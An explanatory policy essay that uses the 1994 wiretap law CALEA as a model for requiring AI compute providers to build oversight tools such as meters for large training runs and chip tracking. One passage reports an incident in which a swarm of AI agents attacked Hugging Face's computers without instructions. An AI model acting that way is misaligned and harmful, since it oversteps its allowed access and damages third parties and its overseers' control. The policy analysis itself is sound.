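# CALEA as a model for requiring AI compute providers to build oversight capabilities

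## What CALEA required and why Congress passed it

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) of 1994 is a United States law that requires telephone companies to build wiretapping capabilities into their networks in advance. Carriers already had to help when an order arrived, but only as far as their equipment allowed. CALEA required them to have equipment that could carry out the order. It did not expand police authority to wiretap, and officers still need a court order or other legal authority for each tap.

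Training the largest AI models takes an enormous amount of computing power, and many developers rent it from other companies. A legislature could similarly require those companies to build tools for overseeing AI development before any regulator had the authority to use them in a particular case. CALEA is a precedent for this, and its long record includes delays, lawsuits and arguments about cost.

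### Wiretaps on the old network

Through the 1950s and into the 1970s, wiretapping a telephone was simple electrical work. A pair of copper wires ran from each telephone to a switch in the phone company's central office and carried everything the subscriber said or heard. Officers with legal authority attached alligator clips to the wire terminals and listened, according to the congressional Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995). A pen register recorded the numbers the subscriber dialed, and a "trap and trace" device recorded the numbers of incoming calls, much as caller ID does. AT&T set the standards for nearly the whole country, so the same methods worked almost everywhere.

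The breakup of AT&T in 1984 ended that uniformity. Meanwhile, computers at the switch took over more of the work of handling calls. With call forwarding, the switch rerouted an incoming call before it reached the subscriber's line, so an officer tapping that line heard nothing. With speed dialing, the subscriber pressed one or two keys and the switch looked up the full number, which never crossed the wire. Digital transmission cut conversations into segments and interleaved them on a shared line. Cellular phones had no wire to tap, so agents needed a connection at the cellular company's switch, and those switches could handle only a limited number of taps at once. By 1993, 80 percent of the major telephone companies' switches were digital, up from nearly half in 1989.

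### The 183 cases

In March 1994 FBI Director Louis Freeh told Congress that an informal survey of federal, state and local agencies had turned up 91 cases in which technology kept them from fully carrying out authorized surveillance. Some people still doubted that there was a problem. The FBI went back to the agencies and returned in April with 183 cases, the original 91 among them. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the main record of what Congress intended, has the breakdown:

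| Obstacle | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cellular system could not handle enough simultaneous taps | 54 |
| Carrier could not capture dialed digits at the same time as the audio | 33 |
| Speed dialing, voice dialing or call waiting hid the number dialed | 20 |
| Carrier could not give access to the target's voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Cellular carrier could not intercept long-distance calls | 4 |
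| Carrier could not separate one person's calls on lines dialed directly into an organization | 4 |
| Carrier could not separate one person's calls on a digital business system (Centrex) | 4 |
| Other | 42 |

The dialed-digit failures were also a cellular problem, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), so about half of the 183 cases involved cellular companies. The most common complaint was a shortage of capacity, which helps explain why Congress regulated the number of taps a network could carry as well as the kinds.

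The list is weak statistical evidence. The FBI gave the subcommittees the details in confidence, and nobody published the number of taps that had gone smoothly over the same period. Hazel Edwards of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, testified that agencies could still conduct most court-approved wiretaps. But a count of obstructed orders also misses the orders that agencies never sought. *Electronic Surveillance* (Edwards 1994) reported that agencies had delayed investigations or not pursued orders because of the technical problems. An association of police technicians told the auditors that police had no means of tapping cellular phones until almost two years after the phones were introduced.

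The industry's concession is probably better evidence than the survey. Senator Patrick Leahy asked Roy Neel, the telephone companies' chief spokesman, whether the police would soon lose much of their ability to wiretap. Neel answered that for a number of new services "that is probably true."

### A duty to help, but no duty to design

American law already required phone companies to cooperate with wiretaps. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that the wiretap statute gave courts no power to make a company assist. Within two months Congress amended the statute to let judges order a carrier to furnish "all information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed for a tap, with compensation for its expenses. No court decided whether a company also had to design its network to make taps possible. For two decades the question hardly came up, because the old network was easy to tap.

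The FBI and the phone companies first tried to fix the problem voluntarily. In March 1993 they formed a joint committee, with teams for cellular service, switches and other technologies, but its recommendations were not binding. The Office of Technology Assessment found that companies would not spend money on solutions unless a law held their competitors to the same requirements. This collective-action problem is a large part of the case for a mandate, even where an industry is willing to help.

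The House Judiciary Committee said the bill balanced a narrow wiretapping capability, the protection of privacy, and the freedom to introduce new technology. Freeh had testified that the aim was to give the police no more and no less access than they already had. The committee accepted this and wrote that the requirements were "both a floor and a ceiling," urging everyone to read them narrowly.

### The four capabilities

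Section 103(a) of the Act lists what a carrier's equipment must be able to do once the government has a court order or other lawful authorization.

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, as they happen, "to the exclusion of any other communications." The duty covers traffic that the carrier itself handles within its service area. The House committee added that it was not promising the police "one-stop shopping": if another company ends up carrying a call, intercepting it is that company's job.

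2. Isolate call-identifying information, meaning the dialing or signaling data that show where a communication comes from and where it goes. The carrier must supply it before, during or immediately after the call, in a form that lets agents match it to the right call. The duty extends only to information that is "reasonably available" to the carrier. Under a pen register or trap-and-trace order alone, the information may not reveal the subscriber's physical location, except so far as the telephone number does.

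3. Deliver both the communications and the call-identifying information in a format that the government can send over its own or leased lines to somewhere other than the carrier's premises. Working out whether an intercepted signal is speech, a fax or data, and turning it into something usable, is the government's task.

4. Do all this unobtrusively, with as little interference as possible to anyone's service, while protecting the privacy of communications that the government has no authority to intercept and the secrecy of the tap itself.

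Privacy is therefore part of the engineering requirement. A system that gave agents a neighbor's calls along with the target's would violate the Act, as would one that gave them no calls at all.

### One intercept from order to delivery

Federal agents can take an ordinary search warrant application straight to a magistrate, but they need a senior Justice Department official's approval before applying for a wiretap. A judge must then find probable cause that the suspect is involved in a specified crime, and must also find that normal investigative methods have failed, look unlikely to succeed or would be too dangerous. Pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials, are much easier to get. As Judge Tatel explained in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), an officer need only certify that the numbers are likely to be relevant to an ongoing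 investigation.

If the judge approves the wiretap, the judge issues two orders. One authorizes the agents to intercept, and the other directs the phone company to set up the tap on specified numbers. The agents take the second order to the carrier, where an employee activates the intercept. The agents cannot activate it themselves from outside. In its 1995 statement of requirements, the FBI wanted carriers to activate the intercept within 24 hours, or within a few hours in an emergency, though some companies disputed parts of the FBI's reading of the Act.

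From that point the carrier's equipment picks out the suspect's calls and the numbers attached to them and sends both over a line to the agents' listening post. The suspect should notice no click, noise or interruption. The agents record what they hear and must try to avoid intercepting conversations unrelated to the case. If the suspect drives into another company's territory and the first carrier loses the call, that carrier must make available the name of the company that has picked it up.

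The order normally lasts 30 days, and a judge can extend it. When it expires, the agents give the recordings to the court, which seals them. The people under surveillance later receive an inventory of the recordings.

### Who does what

Congress assigned the Attorney General to represent law enforcement agencies at every level of government. That meant estimating how many simultaneous taps the networks in each area must support, consulting the industry on technical standards, and reimbursing carriers for some of their upgrades. Congress authorized $500 million for the reimbursements. In February 1995 the Attorney General delegated the work to the FBI, which set up a liaison unit of 70 to 80 people.

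The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, can bring new kinds of company under the Act and exempt others. It can set technical standards if the industry produces none or if someone shows that the industry's standards are deficient, and it can extend deadlines. Covered companies also file with the FCC their policies for keeping intercept systems secure, and have done so electronically since June 2023.

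Carriers bear the main duty. Manufacturers have to supply them with the necessary features on time and at a reasonable charge. Four manufacturers built most of the country's electronic switches, so a modification by one of them could reach a large part of the network. A carrier that fails to comply risks a civil fine of up to $10,000 a day.

Congress gave the carriers four years to comply. The actual history was longer, as the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* show:

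| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | CALEA becomes law, with compliance due in October 1998 |
| December 1997 | An industry association adopts the J-Standard, a technical standard for meeting the Act, over law enforcement's objections |
| 1998 | The FCC moves the deadline to June 2000 |
| August 1999 | The FCC adopts the J-Standard and adds some features that the FBI wanted |
| 2000 | A federal appeals court vacates part of the FCC's order |
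| June 2002 | Final date for telephone carriers to finish upgrading their systems |
| March 2004 | The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration ask the FCC to cover broadband and internet telephony |
| August 2005 | The FCC extends the Act to many of these services |
| June 2006 | A federal appeals court upholds the extension |
| May 2007 | Compliance deadline for the newly covered broadband and internet telephone companies |

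Telephone carriers had nearly eight years to comply, about twice what Congress had planned. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later attributed substantial delay to litigation over what the capability should include. Engineering doesn't seem to have been the main cause. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment judged the industry "highly competent" to solve the technical problems and predicted that any major trouble would come from coordinating so many companies.

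### What a compute provider rents out

A compute provider runs its customers' calculations, much as a telephone carrier transmits its customers' conversations. "Compute" is the AI field's word for computing power, which in practice means time on specialized chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The provider houses the chips in data centers, links them with fast networks, supplies power and cooling, and charges by the hour or under a longer contract. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents the machines and installs its own software.

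The AI model behind a chatbot consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, measures how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Computers repeat these steps a huge number of times. One continuous effort of this kind is called a training run, and for the largest models it uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Customers rent the same kinds of chips to run finished models for their users, which is called inference.

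The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations. One way to estimate the total starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds

Another starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is a rule of thumb for common model designs. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to calculate the adjustments. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The run would take about 104 days on 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieve 40 percent of that.

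A provider has most of the information needed for the hardware estimate. It knows which account rented which chips and for how long, and it can usually see how much data moves in and out and how much electricity the machines draw. The rental records alone are enough to calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. The provider generally doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens, or even whether the customer was training a model, since chips rented for a weather simulation can produce a similar bill.

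Some mix of contract terms, encryption and software barriers ordinarily keeps the provider from seeing a customer's code, data and finished model. The strength of these protections depends on the service. When customers share a physical machine, the provider controls the software layer beneath them and could in principle read what is in memory. It has less access when a customer rents the whole machine. Some providers also sell managed training services, where they run much of the training software themselves and can see much more about the job.

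## What a capability mandate is and the case for applying one to AI compute

A capability mandate is a legal duty to build and maintain the technical means of doing something before anyone has the authority to use them. CALEA, for example, required carriers to have working intercept equipment even if no judge had ever signed an order against one of their customers.

Governments have other ways of making private companies help them. The compute examples in this table are hypothetical.

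| Legal tool | What the company must do | Example for a compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Order to assist | Help with one case after a court asks | Hand over one customer's usage logs |
| Duty to report | Tell the government certain facts | Notify a regulator when a customer trains a very large model |
| Duty to keep records | Retain information in case someone needs it | Store rental records for five years |
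| Mandated design | Use a particular technology | Install one specified monitoring device |
| License | Get permission before starting an activity | Obtain approval before renting out a large cluster |
| Capability mandate | Be able to do a specified thing when lawfully asked | Be able to measure any customer's training run |

A statute can combine several of these. A license could depend on having a certain capability, for instance.

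### Orders to assist

An order to assist is easy to confuse with a mandate, because it can also oblige a company to do technical work. In March 1976 a federal judge authorized the FBI to attach pen registers to two telephones at a suspected gambling operation in New York and ordered the telephone company to help. The company told the agents which wires to look for but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices out of sight. It suggested they string their own cables. Agents canvassed the neighborhood for four days and found nowhere to string cables without alerting the suspects.

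The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, it used pen registers itself for billing and detecting fraud, and the FBI could not carry out the surveillance without its lines. The order required only what already existed, and the FBI had to pay the going rate.

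The government asked for more in February 2016, when a federal court in California ordered Apple to write new software that would get around the security features of one iPhone so that the FBI could work out its passcode. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption* (2016) discusses this dispute, the San Bernardino case, alongside *New York Telephone*. Thirteen days after the California order, in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (2016), New York magistrate judge James Orenstein refused a less demanding request to bypass the passcode on a drug suspect's phone. He reasoned that the All Writs Act does not let a court grant the government a power that Congress has considered and declined to adopt. He also thought it arguable that CALEA explicitly freed a company like Apple from any duty to help. The California dispute ended without a ruling on Apple's objections because the FBI got into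 the phone another way.

The California order required Apple to build something, as a capability mandate would, but it followed a search warrant and concerned one phone. A capability mandate applies to a whole class of companies before any warrant is issued. If other judges shared Orenstein's view, a government would have trouble using one-off orders to make compute providers build new tools and would need a statute.

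### A duty to report and a duty to build a meter

Under a duty to report, a provider might have to disclose every large training run it already knows of. It would need only a form and someone to fill it in, and if it knew nothing about its customers' work, it would have nothing to report.

Suppose a law requires an AI compute provider to build a meter that detects large training runs on its machines. This is a capability mandate, because the provider must become able to find out something it could not before. It must build the meter even if no regulator yet has the authority to see a reading.

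In practice, a duty to report can be hard to distinguish from a capability mandate. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to report foreign customers' training runs for large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested partly on a 2023 executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. Much of the report would be ordinary account information, such as the customer's name, address and means of payment. But as Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article on the constitutional limits of such rules, the draft didn't say how anyone would determine a model's capabilities, which billing records don't show. If a provider can comply only by inspecting the customer's model or data, the duty to report is also an unstated duty to build the means of inspection.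 One practical test for a capability mandate is whether a company could comply on the day the law takes effect, using the systems it already has.

A meter meant to discover unknown training runs has to run all the time and cover every customer large enough to matter, whereas wiretap equipment follows people the police have already named and can stay off until an order arrives. Constant metering is already a kind of surveillance, even if the provider doesn't share the readings until a regulator gets lawful authorization to see them.

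### Who wants oversight tools, and who objects

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a count of 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. CALEA follows the same order, with the capability built before the decision to use it, but the letter doesn't specify who would build the tools.

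Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton 2026) reports that the government could block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. That power is closer to licensing than to a capability mandate, and these duties fall on AI developers rather than compute providers. But Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centers, and a provider could do that only if it knew who its customers were.

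Amodei also supports the Chip Security Act, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The bill comes close to a capability mandate for hardware. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted," according to the March 2026 committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could be a signal that reveals the chip's location, or just periodic on-site audits. The bill therefore names a function and allows several ways of performing it, but it attaches the duty to the chip and lets the Commerce Department pick the method.

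The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, a chipmaker and association member, told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed the account, so it is weaker evidence than the telephone industry's public concession in 1994. In late 2026, Congress was considering the bill for the annual defense package. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a slate of chip measures for that package on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

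Amodei's critics also disagree with each other. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture," because large labs can absorb its fixed costs and companies with small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and add that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why an industry should police itself on terms proposed by its leading company. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate, but agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go further than a federal law.

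Sacks's complaint is weaker when the duty falls on compute providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the main proposal for using providers this way, focuses on customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, which excludes nearly every business adapting a small model. Smaller compute providers would be more likely to have reason to complain about fixed costs.

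### Five premises

For precedents, Heim and colleagues point to airlines that check passengers' identities, communications companies that retain customer data, and banks that watch for money laundering. Lu compares compute monitoring to the long dispute over government "backdoors" into encrypted data. The comparison with CALEA is a constructed one, which joins wiretap law to proposals like these. Its argument for a mandate on compute providers has five premises:

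1. The government has a defined need that only compute providers can meet.
2. Without a mandate, the means of meeting it will be missing.
3. A law can specify the capability by its function, and engineers can build it.
4. The cost and the risks are acceptable.
5. The law can identify the companies it covers.

If all five hold, a legislature has good reason to require the capability. The first two determine whether there is any reason for a mandate, and the last three depend on details of engineering, money, security and coverage.

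### A need that only providers can meet

Governments that regulate AI developers often rely on the developers to report on themselves, and Heim and colleagues argue that companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. A compute provider could supply an independent check. If a law required developers to report any training run that used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold, the provider could confirm whether a customer had crossed it. This task is about as definite as isolating one subscriber's calls.

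Checking compliance is useful only if there is a rule to comply with, though. The European Union has such a rule in its AI Act, which puts strict requirements on models that pose "systemic risk" and uses a compute threshold to help identify them. The United States lost its main federal reporting requirement when the 2023 executive order was revoked. For now, the argument that the United States needs such checks rests mostly on a prediction about what Congress will enact.

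It is harder to show that only providers can meet the need. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying that companies keep their commitments. An evaluator inside a lab can look at training methods, safety tests and internal incidents, while a provider mostly sees chips, hours and network traffic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't currently confirm what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Rental records also wouldn't show whether one AI model had helped build the next, which is the subject of Amodei's speed limit.

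In the incident that worried Amodei most, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in 2026 without instructions to do so. The models were already trained and in use, so a meter that detected only training runs would probably have missed them.

Providers are more useful where there is no evaluator. Amodei warns that one company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behave well. A company that intends to defect is unlikely to invite inspectors in, but it still needs chips. So does a new developer that regulators have never heard of, or a known one that runs part of its work elsewhere. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form, since providers are a very good source on who is using enormous amounts of compute but not on what that compute produces. Even this fails when a developer owns its data centers, because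 the provider is then the company under scrutiny.

### Whether the means would be missing

The FBI could list 183 cases in which technology had obstructed authorized surveillance. A similar list for compute would be hard to compile, because federal regulators have no established program of compute orders for technology to obstruct.

The available evidence on whether a capability mandate is needed is mixed. Heim and colleagues find that providers already collect a wide range of data for billing, marketing and running their services. Much of it would help to establish who a customer is and how much compute they used. For those facts, a duty to keep records might be enough, and a law requiring new equipment would add little. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also use data they can already get to distinguish training runs from other heavy computation, but the techniques for doing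 so still need to be developed.

Providers have commercial reasons not to build oversight capabilities voluntarily. Lu describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete for customers who want privacy. Customers can hold their own encryption keys and buy confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data unreadable to the data center's operator even during processing. A provider that added a monitoring system on its own might lose customers to one that hadn't. Telephone companies had the same collective-action problem before CALEA.

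As confidential computing spreads, providers may see less of their customers' work, much as police could intercept less when the telephone network went digital. Call forwarding frustrated wiretaps by accident, but customers pay for confidential computing because it keeps outsiders from seeing their work, so a mandate that defeated it would take away what they had bought. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, customers might use the same hardware to prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest.

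The best argument for acting early is probably the time it takes to comply. Telephone carriers took nearly eight years to comply with CALEA, while the largest training runs last weeks or months. If Congress waited for an emergency before requiring providers to build monitoring tools, the emergency would be over long before the tools worked. But if providers build early, they risk designing tools to detect today's training runs, only for developers to change how they train.

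### Restoring an old power or creating a new one

Freeh promised that CALEA would give the government no more wiretap access than it already had. Nobody can promise the same about compute, because regulators have never had that kind of access to data centers. Someone could therefore approve of everything in CALEA, which Congress passed in 1994 to preserve an existing power, and still object that a compute mandate would let the government monitor something new. Lu has a related concern that requiring providers to disclose more than usage data could force them to create a government backdoor into customers' stored data. Lu does accept the reporting of objective measurements, such as processing power used or the length of a training run.

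Defenders of a mandate can reply that past access never justified wiretapping. The police could listen in 1960 because copper wires made it easy. If telephones had been impossible to tap from the start, a legislature would still have had to weigh the investigation of serious crime against privacy. Identity checks at airports and banks also gave governments information they had not had before. On this view, a compute mandate should be judged by how dangerous undisclosed training runs are and how much harm it does to look for them.

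This seems right in principle, but it gives up a lot that CALEA's supporters could rely on. The House Judiciary Committee could call the requirements a floor and a ceiling because the old network showed roughly where the ceiling was. Congress could also judge whether the power was useful from decades of wiretap cases. The drafters of a compute mandate would have to invent the ceiling, perhaps by listing the few facts a provider must be able to measure and forbidding the rest, and they would have to argue mainly from forecasts about AI.

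Supporters could still defend a narrower law as preserving the status quo if it required providers to keep as much knowledge of customers and usage as they have today, even as confidential computing spreads. However, this would preserve only the providers' knowledge, and the government would need separate authority to access it.

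## Which companies a capability mandate should cover

If the definition of covered companies is too narrow, customers can move to companies outside it, while too wide a definition makes businesses build equipment nobody will use. Congress gave CALEA a fairly narrow definition and let the FCC add to it. The main court fight over who was covered came from those additions.

### Carriers and exclusions

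CALEA's duties apply to any "telecommunications carrier," which the U.S. Congress defined as a company that transmits or switches communications "as a common carrier for hire." A common carrier sells its service to the general public, as a railroad does. The definition also explicitly includes mobile phone companies.

CALEA excludes information services, meaning services for generating, storing, processing or retrieving information "via telecommunications." It also excludes equipment that carries traffic for private networks, such as a company's internal phone system, and equipment that only connects carriers to one another. The FCC can exempt other classes of carriers after consulting the Attorney General.

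CALEA exempts a company only "insofar as" it provides information services, so a company can have duties for one part of its business and none for another. For example, the House Judiciary Committee said in 1994 that the Act applied to a voice mail message while the network was redirecting it to the mailbox, but not once it was in storage.

Renting out AI chips looks like an information service, which CALEA exempts, because the customer sends data over a network and the provider offers the means of processing it. CALEA's definition of covered companies is therefore little use for reaching compute providers, and a mandate for them would need a new one.

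The FCC's power to add companies is known as the substantial replacement provision. It has three conditions:

1. The company provides switching or transmission of communications.
2. Its service is "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service."
3. Treating the company as a carrier is in the public interest.

### How the FCC reached the internet

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had never used this power when the Justice Department and two other agencies asked it in 2004 to extend CALEA to broadband and internet telephony. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) covered both. The broadband rule applied to "facilities-based" providers, roughly those that run the cable, satellite, radio or power-line connections themselves.

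Some companies objected that "switching" in 1994 meant the circuit switches of the telephone network. The FCC read the word to include internet routers and the software that directs internet calls. It reasoned that the provision could otherwise never reach the digital services Congress wrote it for.

The second condition was harder. A "substantial portion" could mean a large share of the country's telephone customers, and some companies argued that the FCC could add only services in widespread use. The FCC decided that replacing one significant function of a single subscriber's telephone service was enough, so it could add a new service that still had few users. In 1994, a telephone line carried voice calls, which internet telephony later replaced, and connected home computers to the internet by dial-up, which broadband replaced.

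To decide whether covering broadband providers served the public interest, the FCC considered the effects on competition, new technology, and public safety and national security. It argued that covering every provider would favor none of them and would stop criminals from moving to less regulated networks. It also noted that companies had kept building broadband networks in the year since it proposed to cover them. This is weak evidence about the mandate's effect on new technology, because the companies had not yet had to pay to comply.

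The FCC first planned to cover only "managed" internet telephony, but dropped the idea because nobody could apply the distinction reliably. It settled on "interconnected" services, which let a customer both call ordinary telephone numbers and receive calls from them. An outsider can easily check whether a service does this. Once a service met the test, the Act applied to all its calls, including those that never used the telephone network.

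The FCC did not apply CALEA to cafés, hotels and similar places that bought internet access for their patrons, but it did apply it to the companies that sold them the access. When a broadband company and an internet telephone company were involved in the same call, the FCC covered both because each had different information. The broadband company carried the data but was unlikely to know about call forwarding or conference calls, which the telephone company handled.

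The Federal Communications Commission first decided which companies had to comply and gave them 18 months from November 14, 2005 to do so fully. It left the details of the capabilities, and the question of cost, to a later order. A compute mandate written in that sequence would have the same flaw, since a provider can't budget for a meter without knowing what the meter must measure.

### The majority and Judge Edwards

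The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, challenged the order along with several other groups. They had a good argument that broadband was an information service under CALEA, rather than a carrier's service. The FCC had already classified broadband as an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Supreme Court had upheld that classification in 2005, and CALEA's definition of an information service is almost identical to the 1996 Act's.

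The D.C. Circuit's *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006) nevertheless upheld the order by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, asked only whether the FCC's reading was reasonable, under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. He concluded that it was, because the two laws differ in purpose and structure. Congress passed the 1996 law to deregulate communications and CALEA to help law enforcement. The 1996 law has no substantial replacement provision, and it excludes information services altogether, while CALEA excludes companies only "insofar as" they provide them. The FCC could therefore apply CALEA to the transmission part of broadband alone.

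Judge Harry Edwards called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook." By definition, an information service reaches the customer "via telecommunications," so every information service has a transmission component. If the FCC could regulate that component separately, Edwards wrote, the exclusion would protect nothing. The FCC had offered email storage as an example of a service that would still be excluded. Edwards answered that storage separated from transmission is no longer offered "via telecommunications," so by the FCC's logic the exclusion would not cover it either.

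Edwards would have let the FCC apply CALEA to internet telephony, which does what a telephone does and which the FCC had never classified as an information service. He thought the FCC needed a new statute to apply it to broadband.

Edwards probably had the better reading of the exclusion. His reading also left the replacement provision with some effect, since it could still cover internet telephony. But the majority didn't need to show that its own reading was the best one because, as it acknowledged, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading even when it preferred another.

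Neither opinion helps a regulator apply the Act to data centers. The majority stressed that web hosting and stored email remained outside the Act, and rented computing is more like these services than like a telephone line.

The provision also became outdated because Congress tied the power to local telephone service. A decade later, lawyers were arguing over which part of that service cable modems had replaced. A compute law will probably need a power to add new services, such as networks that pool chips from many owners for one training run. It would be safer to tie that power to a lasting criterion, like the ability to support a training run of a stated size, and to state explicitly that it overrides the exclusions.

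### The universities' bill

Universities objected mainly to the cost. The American Council on Education estimated that compliance would cost colleges about $450 per student, or $7 billion in all, according to Inside Higher Ed. An association of campus communications staff surveyed its 700 members anonymously, and none had a wiretap in place. Of the hundreds of wiretaps police ran across the country in 2003, only a dozen involved computer networks of any kind.

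The $7 billion figure was close to a worst case. College officials expected to replace routers and switches throughout their networks, and Wigen (2006), writing in the magazine of the college technology association EDUCAUSE, noted that one large campus had recently spent nearly $18 million on such an upgrade. But nobody yet knew what compliance would require. The survey provided little evidence about future demand. Still, the colleges could reasonably argue that the expected benefit was tiny, and they offered a cheaper substitute in which each campus would name an official whom police could reach at any hour for help installing a tap.

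The colleges lost in court, but most still avoided the mandate. The FCC's order excluded private networks, except for the facilities that "support" their connection to the public internet. The colleges feared that the FCC would use the word "support" to cover entire campus networks. The D.C. Circuit called this fear premature because the FCC had not done so. Dartmouth's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA)* explains that, after the ruling, a college could claim exemption if it ran a private network and did not itself support the connection to the internet. The American Council on Education concluded that most colleges were largely exempt.

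They had therefore spent many months fighting a cost that most of them would never have to pay. This happened partly because the broadband rule had no size limit. A small campus and a national cable company both carried internet traffic, and whether the rule treated them differently depended on the meaning of "private" and "support." The FCC asked whether it should exempt some groups, such as small rural wireless companies, but it set no general size threshold in 2005. A compute law could avoid much of this trouble by setting a numerical minimum size.

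### Makers of switches and makers of chips

A carrier can't add a feature to a switch if the manufacturer won't supply it, so section 106 of CALEA requires manufacturers to help, at a reasonable charge. Carriers must consult manufacturers about current and planned equipment. The duty to help also applies to companies that supply software for a network's internal signaling and switching.

The manufacturer owes this duty to the carriers that use its equipment. It must supply only what a carrier needs to comply, and it doesn't have to intercept anything itself. The limit on price is useful because a carrier that faces a legal deadline and already depends on one company's switches has little bargaining power.

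AI chipmakers resemble the four big switch makers of the 1990s in some ways. A change by one of those companies could reach much of the phone industry, and a change to Nvidia's hardware or built-in software could reach much of the AI compute industry, because Nvidia supplies a large share of the chips that cloud companies rent out. Some capabilities would also be hard to build without the chipmaker. A provider can count rented hours on its own, but it can't get a trustworthy signed statement of what software a chip is running unless the manufacturer has built in that feature.

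The comparison is also weaker because information about a training run is spread across several systems. A telephone switch did most of the processing for a call, so its maker could supply most of what a wiretap needed. For a training run, the provider's billing system has the customer's name, the network equipment has the traffic between machines, and the software that divides a server among customers comes from another source. A compute version of section 106 would have to include the makers of network equipment and of that server software. Google and Amazon also design some of their own AI chips, so for part of their business the provider and the chipmaker are the same company.

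Chipmakers also sell to customers that a provider mandate might leave out, including AI developers that own their data centers and buyers abroad. Section 106 would not cover those sales, because it only requires manufacturers to help companies that already have a duty. The Chip Security Act would cover the exported chips, regardless of the buyer. A legislature could start with section 106 if it wanted independent checks on rented computing, but it would need to regulate manufacturers directly to track every advanced chip.

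### The 2024 surveillance definition

A recent change to US foreign-intelligence law concerning data centers shows the risk of loose drafting. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, and it required "electronic communication service providers" to help. In 2023 the secret court that oversees the program ruled that one type of company didn't fit the definition of such a provider. The type is classified, but it was reportedly a data center for cloud computing (Goitein 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*).

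Congress could have added data centers to the list. But the type of company was secret, so the Biden administration proposed wording broad enough to conceal it, as a coalition of civil liberties groups complained in a letter posted by the Brennan Center for Justice (2024). The version that Congress passed in April 2024 covered providers of any service who had access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Congress exempted hotels, residential buildings, food service establishments, and community facilities such as libraries. Goitein reads the law as still covering grocery stores, barber shops, and the landlords of office buildings.

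Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, conceded that the provision "could have been drafted better." In his *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), he wrote that Congress meant to reach only the type of company in the court case, and that the government wanted help from an "extremely small" number of them. The committee promised to work on narrowing the provision in the next intelligence bill. Two years later, the change was still only a proposal in a pending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

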